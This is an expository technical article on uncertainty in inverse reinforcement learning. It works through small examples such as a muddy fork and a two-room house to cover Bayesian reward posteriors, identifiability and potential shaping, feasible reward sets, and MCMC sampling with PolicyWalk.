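# Measuring uncertainty over reward functions learned from demonstrations

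## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and where the uncertainty comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much a person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works for chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, but there is no ready-made score for cleaning a table. IRL starts instead from demonstrations, which are recorded actions or sequences of actions by a person doing the task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application, in Google Maps. Engineers there fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences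 to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives methods for picking the one that sets the observed behaviour furthest apart from alternative behaviours.

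Most large applications still keep a single best-fitting reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this can go wrong. Several rewards may explain the same behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, and real demonstrations are limited. In a four-state example from Ramachandran and Amir, a person keeps steering back to a state from which chance sometimes leads on to two others. A high reward at any of these three states would explain the behaviour, so Ramachandran and Amir concluded that the inference has to produce a probability distribution over rewards.

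A machine with a distribution over reward functions can respond to its uncertainty by acting cautiously or asking for another demonstration. But the distribution can be too narrow. This produces false certainty, where the reported uncertainty is smaller than the data and a correct model would justify. How false certainty arises depends on what goes into the calculation.

### States, actions and regret

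The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Most papers assume that the learner knows everything except r. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its size, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. The value of a policy in a state, V^π(s), is the discounted total that the policy can expect to collect from there, and V\*(s) is the value of the best policy. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards:

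Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V\*(s′)]

The first term is the immediate reward for the action. The second is the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over the states the action could lead to.

A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy under the same reward, V\*(s) − V^π(s). Because regret depends on the reward, anyone unsure of the reward is also unsure of the regret. The regret of the apprentice policy, the one the machine follows based on what it has learned, determines how badly things can go.

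In a simple example, a person at a fork, A, can either cross mud or take a detour. The mud has a reward of −c, where c is unknown to the observer, and the detour has a reward of −4. Both routes lead to the same place in one step, so discounting does not matter and the Q-values are −c for the mud and −4 for the detour. The observer considers c = 1, 9 and 20 equally likely. If a machine later adopts the policy "always take the detour", its regret is 3 if c = 1 and zero otherwise. The policy "always cross" has regret 0, 5 or 16 for c = 1, 9 or 20 respectively. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger problem of the same kind, a grid in which the learner does not know the rewards of mud, water and lava.

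### A model of the person

To get from behaviour back to rewards, the observer needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the behavioural model. The simplest one has the person always choosing the best action, but people make mistakes, and under that model a single slip would rule out the true reward altogether. A common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β times its Q-value):

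P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions a′ available in the state, and the reward r determines the Q-values. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best action. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another shows that, for a given β, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values. At β = 1, the person chooses an action whose Q-value is higher by 1 about 2.7 times as often as the alternative, and one whose Q-value is higher by 5 about 148 times as often.

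Ramachandran and Amir add two assumptions: the person is trying to maximise reward, rather than exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time. It follows that each recorded choice is independent of the others once the reward is given, and the probability of the whole record D is a product:

P(D | r) = P(a₁ | s₁, r) × P(a₂ | s₂, r) × …

The randomness in this formula can be interpreted in two ways. Economists used the same formula in models of repeated choice for decades before it reached IRL. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, a person always chooses the best action, but the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the person sometimes chooses a worse action by mistake. Both interpretations give the same probabilities for a single choice. The probabilities differ over longer tasks, because the economists also include the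 hidden influences when they calculate future value, so the same recorded behaviour can lead to different inferred rewards.

Bayes' rule turns the model around. Write P(r) for the prior, the probability given to each candidate reward before seeing the demonstrations. The posterior, the probability after seeing them, is

P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / P(D)

where P(D) is the sum of the numerator over all candidates and makes the posterior add up to 1. The prior is a real choice. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform one for an observer with no information, one concentrated near zero when most states probably carry no reward to speak of, and one with peaks at both ends of the range when the task has a few goals and little else of value.

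### One observed detour

Suppose the person at A takes the detour, and let β = 1. For a given c, the formula gives the chance of that choice as

exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−c)) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − c))

A person who minds mud only slightly, with a penalty of c = 1, would go round it with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 0.0474. For c = 9 the probability is 0.9933, and for c = 20 it differs from 1 by about one part in nine million. Multiplying each probability by the prior for that value of c, then dividing by the sum of these products, 0.6802, gives the posterior.

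| Cost of mud, c | Prior | Chance of a detour | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.0474 | 0.0158 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 0.3333 | 0.9933 | 0.3311 | 0.487 |
| 20 | 0.3333 | 1.0000 | 0.3333 | 0.490 |

The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how spread out it is, and so how much uncertainty remains. Three equally likely candidates have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For the posterior, the three terms are 0.126, 0.506 and 0.504, which add up to about 1.14 bits. The detour therefore reduced the entropy by about 0.45 bits. Nearly all of that reduction came from c = 1 becoming very unlikely.

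A method that kept only the most probable reward would report c = 20 here, because its probability is 0.490 and the next most probable value's is 0.487. The result would not show that another value of c, different by more than a factor of two, was almost as probable.

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula varies with the reward, so it affects the posterior. In this example, the detour has a Q-value of −4 under all three candidate rewards. Without the denominator, all three would fit the observation equally well and the posterior would stay at a third each. The detour is informative only because the person turned down another option, whose value enters through the denominator. Ramachandran and Amir wrote the denominator as a normalising constant and dropped it in the analysis of their sampling algorithm, as if it were the same for every reward. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) write the sum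 out in full.

How much the remaining 1.14 bits of uncertainty matter depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected regret. The mean cost of the mud is now 14.2, far above the detour's cost of 4, so the apprentice should take the detour. Its expected regret is 0.023 × 3, or about 0.07, down from 1 before the observation. The apprentice has little left to learn for this choice, but a psychologist who wants to know how much the person dislikes mud still has much to learn. Bajgar and colleagues call the apprentice's aim apprenticeship learning and the psychologist's aim reward learning. If a landslide raised the cost of the detour to 12, the right choice would depend on whether c is 9 or 20, so the apprentice would need to know this too.

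### Four sources of uncertainty

The figure of 1.14 bits is correct if the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, if the true cost is among the three candidates, and if the arithmetic is right. Uncertainty about a reward can come from too few demonstrations, rewards that predict the same behaviour, approximate computation, and doubt about the model itself. These four sources behave differently as data come in. Similar divisions exist for machine learning in general. For uncertainty due to missing knowledge, *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) separates the parts that come from having one dataset rather than another, from how the learning procedure happened to run, and from the model.

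The most familiar source of uncertainty is having too few demonstrations, and more data removes it, though sometimes slowly. A second detour would reduce the probability of c = 1 to about 0.001. Separating c = 9 from c = 20 takes much longer, because a person with c = 9 crosses the mud only about once in 150 visits. After ten detours in a row, the posterior is 0.483 for c = 9 and 0.517 for c = 20, and the entropy is still 1.00 bits. Making c = 20 twenty times as probable as c = 9 would take about 450 detours with no crossings.

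Some rewards remain indistinguishable however many choices the observer sees at A. Suppose the observer also considers a reward that assigns −12 to the mud and −7 to the detour. The gap is 5, as it is for −9 and −4, so the chance of a detour is 0.9933 under both, and any record of choices at A fits them equally well. The posterior odds between the two rewards therefore equal the prior odds. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who worked out which rewards lead to the same policy in one class of problems, report that Russell noted in 1998 that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

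An exactly computed posterior covers both sources of uncertainty. It stays wide when data are scarce, and it stays spread over rewards that predict the same choices, provided the prior includes those rewards. Fixing the detour at 4 ruled out the pair (12, 7) before any data arrived, so a low entropy for c is partly a result of that assumption. Economists often make a similar assumption by treating the reward of one action in each state as known, which Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". If the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still return the wrong rewards.

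Approximate computation is another source of uncertainty. The fork example avoids it because its three candidates take only three lines of arithmetic. A grid of 100 squares with three possible rewards for each has 3¹⁰⁰ candidates, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and the computer must solve a planning problem to find the Q-values for a candidate before it can score it. Practical methods therefore visit a sample of rewards or fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard sampling approach may have to solve that planning problem thousands of times. Shortcuts save time but can distort the reported uncertainty. A fast method by Chan and van der Schaar (2021) learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the Q-values, and ties the two together. Bajgar and colleagues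 (2026) observe that this makes the variance of the reward much smaller than in the true posterior. The extra confidence comes from the approximation rather than the person's behaviour, so more demonstrations will not necessarily remove it.

Doubt about the model is a different kind of uncertainty, because the posterior is calculated on the assumption that the model is correct. Every probability in the table assumes the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and no row covers the possibility that the formula is wrong. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the likelihood "almost never exactly represents how the data were generated", which calls the resulting inferences into question. For IRL, Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic behavioural model will ever be entirely free of such error, because the relation between what people want and what they do is so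 complicated. Even an exact posterior omits this source of uncertainty unless someone widens the model to include it as an unknown.

Most papers treat β as known, but the model of the fork is easily widened by supposing that the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, where 0.1 describes a much more careless chooser. With β = 0.1, the probability of a detour is 0.426, 0.622 or 0.832 for c = 1, 9 and 20, so a detour is much weaker evidence about the cost. Averaging over the two values of β and applying Bayes' rule again gives posterior probabilities of 0.121, 0.412 and 0.467, with an entropy of 1.41 bits. Uncertainty about β has removed more than half of the information the detour seemed to give. Even so, the wider model accounts only for the doubts that someone thought to include. If the person took the detour out of habit, or because a friend lives along it, neither value of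 β describes the choice, and 1.41 bits also understates the uncertainty.

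## Rewards that demonstrations cannot tell apart

Some uncertainty about a reward remains however many demonstrations are collected, as with the cost pairs (9, 4) and (12, 7) for the mud and the detour at the fork. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it. If it is not identifiable, a better algorithm does not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two rewards that lead to the same policy also lead to the same distribution of recorded behaviour, so no estimator that uses only the record can distinguish them.

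### Zero reward, scale and potential shaping

The simplest example is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns zero reward, so every policy is optimal, including the one the person follows. An observer who assumes only that the person acts optimally therefore cannot rule out that the person is indifferent to everything. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that watching the person in more environments does not change this. No algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise indifferent people without also misjudging some people with real preferences, because an indifferent person may behave in the same way as they do.

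The Boltzmann model does rule out the zero reward. If all Q-values are equal, the person at the fork takes the detour half the time, so ten detours in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

That model has a different ambiguity, in the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k multiplies every Q-value by k. The Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and the Q-value, so dividing β by k cancels the change. A person with β = 1 and rewards of −9 and −4 takes the detour with probability 0.9933. So does a person with β = 0.5 and rewards of −18 and −8, who feels twice as strongly but chooses less carefully. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people travel, notes the same trade-off between the sizes of the reward and the noise.

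Fixing β in advance removes the ambiguity, but only by assumption. The choice of β does not affect which policy comes out as best, but it does affect regret. For example, "always cross" loses 5 under the smaller rewards and 10 under the larger ones. Any regret figure in units of reward therefore depends on the chosen β.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the following change to a reward function leaves the optimal policies as they were:

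R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that the action leads to, and the potential Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. Each step adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for entering a state and subtracts Φ(s) for leaving one. The subtraction for leaving a state comes one step after the addition for entering it, so discounting multiplies it by an extra γ and the two cancel. Over a long sequence, only the first subtraction remains, −Φ(s) for the starting state. It is the same whichever action the person takes first, so all the Q-values in a state change by the same amount and the differences between them don't change.

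Suppose a person can be in a study or a lounge, and at each step can stay or go to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9. The person gets a reward of 1 for each step they stay in the lounge and nothing otherwise. We then shape this reward with a potential of 0 for the study and 10 for the lounge.

| State and action | Reward | Q-value | Shaped reward | Q-value after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
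| Study, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Study, go to lounge | 0 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Lounge, stay | 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Lounge, go to study | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 |

One of the two reward functions describes a person who enjoys being in the lounge. The other describes a person who gets nothing from being there but likes walking in and hates walking out. Under both, going to the lounge is better than staying in the study by 0.9, and staying in the lounge is better than leaving it by 1.9. With β = 1, both people therefore leave the study 71% of the time and stay in the lounge 87% of the time.

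The pair of rewards at the fork is also an example of shaping, with a potential of 3 at A and 0 at the places the two routes lead to. Adding a constant to every reward is another example. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to each reward. Adding a constant is sure to leave the best behavior unchanged only if the person cannot influence how long the task lasts, since an extra 1 at every step gives someone who could finish early a reason to delay. For this reason, the usual definition requires the potential to be zero in states that end the task.

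*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out how much the reward can still vary once the policy is known. It studies a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, a person who also values keeping their choices random. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any assignment of values to the states, exactly one reward function produces both. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. In the two-room example, there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free.

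Later work has extended the result to much more general state and action spaces. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the possible rewards in these spaces differ only by potential shaping and by arbitrary changes to the reward for events that never happen under the person's policy. A method can return a single answer by adding a constraint, or normalisation, that selects one of these rewards, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods impose a hidden constraint by tacitly treating the person as short-sighted, which is like giving every state the same value.

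### When the ambiguity matters

Whether any of this causes trouble depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this idea into a test. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the data that would result from unlimited observation. Rewards with the same f(R) form a group that the data cannot split. The intended use is another function, g, which might take a reward and return the best policy in some environment. The data are good enough for the use if

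f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In other words, all the members of a group have to give the same answer to the question that the user cares about.

In the two-room example, f returns the person's Boltzmann policy. If g returns the best policy for a machine in the same rooms, the test succeeds, because shaping does not change that policy, which is to go to the lounge and stay there.

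Now suppose the door from the study jams, so that trying to go to the lounge leaves the machine in the study. Under the original reward, a machine that starts in the lounge should stay there and collect a total of 10. Under the shaped reward in the table, trying the door still earns 9 each time, so the machine would take a penalty of 10 to leave the lounge and then try the jammed door for ever, for a discounted total of 71. It would lose the entire 10 available under the original reward. The observer could not have detected this problem from any demonstration given before the door jammed.

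The table assigns rewards to actions, whatever they lead to. The problem gets worse if the reward may also depend on the resulting state. "Trying the door and remaining in the study" then has its own reward, which could be anything because this never happened in the demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action has different consequences in the new environment, then for any expected reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. This situation is common because designers often train a robot in a simulation that differs slightly from the real world.

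In the same framework, a person who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best in each state they visit, but not by how much. In the two rooms, going to the lounge might beat staying in the study by 0.9 or by 900. A Boltzmann-rational person with a known β also reveals the margins, because how often they make a mistake depends on how much worse it is than the best action. Skalse and colleagues show that potential shaping is then the only ambiguity left for rewards that depend only on states and actions.

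Noisy behaviour can therefore be more informative than perfect behaviour. At the fork, a perfect chooser always takes the detour, whether c is 9 or 20, so an observer could never tell which value is correct from its choices there. A Boltzmann-rational chooser occasionally crosses the mud, and does so far more often if c is 9 than if it is 20. Mistakes also take people to places that a perfect chooser would never visit, where perfect demonstrations barely constrain the reward.

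The extra information is only as reliable as the formula for mistakes. Skalse and colleagues find the same advantage when people compare two sequences of behaviour, but warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people make mistakes for reasons unrelated to how much reward is lost, the observer will infer differences in reward that do not exist.

The test also fails in a case involving discounting, even though the environment stays the same. The standard model shrinks rewards by the same factor at every step, but behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of buying a gym membership, with a reward of −1, then exercising, with a reward of −16, and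 then receiving a benefit worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising.

An observer generally cannot infer this person's reward well enough to compute what someone with consistent, exponential discounting would do, even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts. The proof shows that in nearly every task of bounded length, whatever the true reward is, some other reward produces identical behaviour but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when both kinds of discounting shrink a reward one step away by the same factor.

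### Evidence that arrives slowly

Some rewards predict behaviour that differs so slightly that it takes a lot of data to tell them apart. Statisticians call this weak identification, and in a small dataset it looks just like permanent ambiguity. After ten detours at the fork, an observer is still almost evenly split between c = 9 and c = 20, just as one who started with equal belief in the pairs (9, 4) and (12, 7) would be.

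Enough detours would distinguish c = 20 from c = 9. The 450 or so worked out earlier would give odds of 20 to 1 for c = 20, although a person with c = 9 would still produce such a run about 5% of the time. Evidence for c = 9 could come much faster, since a single crossing favours it by about 60,000 to 1. Neither detours nor crossings would change the odds between the pairs (9, 4) and (12, 7).

An observer can tell which situation applies by comparing the policies that the candidate rewards predict, but not from the width of the posterior. If the policies differ in any state the person might reach, more data can help, and the size of the difference indicates how much data it would take.

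### Sets of rewards instead of probabilities

One response to ambiguity is to stop assigning probabilities within a group and report the whole group. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, define the feasible reward set as all the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. Ng and Russell had described this set indirectly in 2000, through the inequalities that its members must satisfy. It can also be written out directly. A reward belongs to the set if it has the form

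r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

where V can be any function of the state, and A is zero for the actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. V provides the freedom of potential shaping. A is the margin by which an action falls short, which optimal behaviour does not reveal. In the two rooms, V = 9 for the study, V = 10 for the lounge and margins of 0.9 and 1.9 give back the original reward.

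Suppose the detour's reward is fixed at −4. If a person who always acts optimally takes the detour at the fork, the feasible set contains every c of 4 or more. The set needs no prior, so it is harder to mistake an assumption for a finding. But the set does not rank its members, so the observer cannot say that c = 5 is more plausible than c = 5,000.

Much of the research on feasible sets asks how much data it takes to estimate one when the learner knows neither the expert's policy nor the consequences of actions. Metelli and colleagues analysed how errors in both carry over to the reward and then to the learned policy. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower limit for tasks that last H steps, with S states and A actions. To estimate the set to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, any method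 needs a number of samples of at least the order of

(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples needed. Sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state. Problems with very many states require too many samples for this to be practical, and *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) reports that no earlier algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle them. A fixed dataset limits estimation further, and according to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), researchers in that setting have turned to estimating two sets, one inside the feasible set and one containing it.

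*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) introduced AceIRL, an algorithm that needs no simulator. It explores the environment itself and observes what the expert would do there. It keeps a confidence interval for each reward, plans its exploration to shrink the intervals that matter for plausibly optimal policies, and stops when a bound on the remaining error is small enough. In the worst case it needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples for rewards of a fixed maximum size, the same as the paper's bound for uniform sampling with a simulator.

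In a test with four paths of uncertain difficulty, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to reach a set level of regret, compared with 17,800 for random exploration. In a small grid world, the two did about equally well: AceIRL needed 48 samples and random exploration needed 45.

The guarantee covers the set of rewards and does not identify the person's reward within it. Every reward in either the true set or the estimated set must have a close match in the other, where closeness refers to the performance of the resulting policies. The zero reward is in both sets and matches itself, so an estimate can satisfy the guarantee and still contain a reward that ranks all policies equally. The confidence intervals can be misread too. Lindner and colleagues write that they bound the difference between any reward in the true set and any in the estimated one. That cannot hold as worded, because the intervals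 shrink towards zero as data accumulate while the set itself stays wide. The intervals bound the distance from a reward to its nearest match, so a narrow interval does not mean that the method has identified the person's reward.

People do not always act optimally, and a feasible set that assumes they do can exclude the true reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared limit on how much value their behaviour loses compared with optimal behaviour. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it. At the fork, if a person with a declared limit of ε takes the detour, the set contains every c of at least 4 − ε. With ε = 3, the smallest reward in the set is c = 1.

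The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, so none of them was close to optimal. The results were scored by how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the recovered reward, with zero being perfect. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A method that fitted a single reward to the pooled data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. Demonstrators who each have different partial knowledge can thus together rule out rewards that none of them could rule out alone.

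This result depends on the declared limits and on a rule for choosing a reward from the set, neither of which comes from the demonstrations. The theory assumes that the limits are large enough to keep the true rewards in the set. If someone declares ε = 0 for a careless demonstrator, the set looks small because it excludes the true rewards. A constant reward still satisfies every limit, so Kim and colleagues use a separate rule that favours rewards with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a policy known to be bad.

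Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the risk of choosing one reward from the feasible set. The test of Skalse and colleagues gives a yes or no, but a user may tolerate a small disagreement between the members of a group. Lazzati and Metelli define a loss for the intended use and choose the output that minimizes the largest loss any reward in the feasible set could cause.

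In their example, a person called Alice attaches different values to objects on a road, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers one driving policy to another. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, leave a feasible set of rewards for which the answer ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward from the set could give an answer that is wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers, and a method that returned only one reward would not show this.

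### Changing the environment or the discount factor

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity that is permanent in one environment into the part that another environment could resolve and the part that none could. If a person always acts optimally and the reward depends only on the state, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change behaviour in any environment. They regard this as a difference in units, like dollars and cents. Except for the constant reward, observing the person in other environments could resolve all the remaining ambiguity.

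They illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent would do this if only x were rewarding, but also if a square y on the way had a smaller reward of its own. Moving the walls can force the agent to choose between the two squares. In one arrangement, it goes to y, which is 4 steps away, rather than x, which is 11 steps away. This shows that y is rewarding and limits how much smaller its reward can be than x's.

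If the experimenter can set the consequences of actions at will, a few environments are enough to estimate each state's reward. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until only the best state is left. The worst state is found in the same way. Then, in each remaining state, the agent can stay or accept a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter worsens the odds each time the agent accepts and improves them each time it declines, so each round halves the range in which that state's reward can lie. With 64 states, this takes 6 environments to find the best state, 6 to find the worst, and 7 to place all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

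Few experimenters have that much control. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Amin and Singh allowed changes only to the walls. The largest reward was 10, and their best result from a single maze still had an error above 5. The experimenter can then choose the next environment to learn more about the agent's reward function.

If a person makes mistakes at a known rate, observing their behaviour in two environments is typically enough to determine their reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved this for environments where the reward is the same but the consequences of actions or the discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second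 produces the same wrong reward, because that reward would fit the behaviour in both.

In the two-room example, suppose the observer also watches a less patient person, with a discount factor of 0.5, who is known to have the same reward and the same β of 1. This person leaves the study for the lounge 62% of the time under the original reward and 99% of the time under the shaped reward, which gives 9 immediately for entering the lounge. No amount of data from the patient person could separate the two rewards, but if the original is true, about three of the less patient person's visits to the study would on average favour it by 20 to 1.

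If the second person's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the theorem still applies, but the two rewards now predict 70.9% and 72.9%, and reaching the same odds from choices in the study takes about 3,000 visits. Cao and colleagues warn that when the two situations are too alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. Proving that a reward is identifiable therefore doesn't establish whether a realistic dataset identifies it. The result also depends on knowing that both people share one reward and how each of them discounts.

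### Certainty that comes only from the prior

A Bayesian method can report high confidence in one reward even when the demonstrations cannot distinguish it from others. The demonstrations can change the total probability of a group of indistinguishable rewards, but, as in the fork example, the posterior odds between any two of them equal the prior odds.

Demonstrations can raise or lower the total probability of a group of reward functions they cannot tell apart, but the relative probabilities within the group stay the same as in the prior.

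This is easy to miss because the data can still rule out other rewards. Suppose an observer of the two rooms starts with a probability of 0.80 for the zero reward, 0.19 for the original reward and 0.01 for the shaped one. After a long record rules out the zero reward, the original reward has a probability of 0.95, and the entropy has fallen from 0.78 to 0.29 bits. The observer has learned only that the person is not indifferent, although these figures make it look as though the observer has learned that the person enjoys the lounge. The odds of the original reward against the shaped one are still 19 to 1, as they were at the start.

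Routine technical choices can produce much more extreme odds. A common prior draws each reward independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 3, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the original reward over the shaped one, because the shaped rewards of 9 and −10 are large. With a standard deviation of 10, the odds are about 2.5 to 1. Watching the person for longer would not change either observer's odds, but only the observer with odds of 2.5 to 1 would take precautions before sending a machine into a building where a door might jam.

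Some prior is unavoidable, and a preference for small or simple rewards may be sensible, but the confidence it produces does not come from the demonstrations. Low entropy alone does not show how much of the confidence is due to the prior and how much to the demonstrations. Repeating the inference with another prior is a useful check, although with little data the answer would change anyway. A more direct check is to apply shaping to a reward with high posterior probability and measure how much less probable the shaped version is. Both versions fit the behaviour equally well, so any drop comes entirely from the prior.

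## Computing a distribution over reward functions

With only three candidate rewards at the fork, Bayes' rule gave the posterior exactly. Larger tasks need an approximation, either a sample of rewards or a simpler distribution fitted to the posterior. This approximation can be much narrower than the true posterior, even when the demonstrations are good, the prior is sensible and the model of the person is accurate.

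### PolicyWalk: sampling rewards

The oldest of these methods is PolicyWalk, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the candidates that spends time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The rewards it visits form the sample. Each step has four parts:

1. Change the current reward function slightly to get a proposed one.
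2. Solve the planning problem to find the Q-values under the proposed reward.
3. Put those Q-values into the Boltzmann formula to find the probability of the demonstrations, and multiply it by the prior probability of the proposed reward.
4. Divide the result by the same product for the current reward. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposed reward. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay put.

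P(D) is hard to compute, but it appears in both products and cancels. At the fork, a walk over c = 1, 9 and 20 could propose one of the other two values at random at each step. After one observed detour, it would accept a move from c = 9 to c = 1 only 4.8% of the time (0.0474/0.9933), but it would always accept the reverse. In the long run it would spend about 2% of its time at c = 1, which matches the posterior computed earlier.

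Solving the planning problem takes the most computation. PolicyWalk avoids some of this work by storing the best policy for the current reward and replanning only if some other action does better under the proposed reward. The two rewards are neighbours, so the old policy usually needs only a few corrections.

A walk of this kind gives the right answer if it runs long enough, but it is hard to know how long that is. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows no faster than the square of the number of states, N, provided that the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They argued that this condition isn't restrictive because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. But shrinking the rewards at a fixed β has the same effect as lowering β, so it amounts to assuming a much noisier person, whose demonstrations carry little information.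 If the noise stays the same instead, the bound grows exponentially with N. The bound is also very loose. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1/N, it contains a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

In practice, researchers judge whether the walk has settled by looking at the samples, which can mislead them. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, used a sampler that also replans for every proposal. Their demonstrations came from two kinds of people with different rewards, and the sampler had to both sort them into groups and infer each group's reward. After 300 rounds, runs with five different settings all found three groups and had the same sorting score, 0.458 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This agreement made the answer look reliable, but a run of 500 rounds found the two true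 groups and scored 1. Katupilla and Lakshminath concluded that the shorter runs had got stuck at an intermediate answer.

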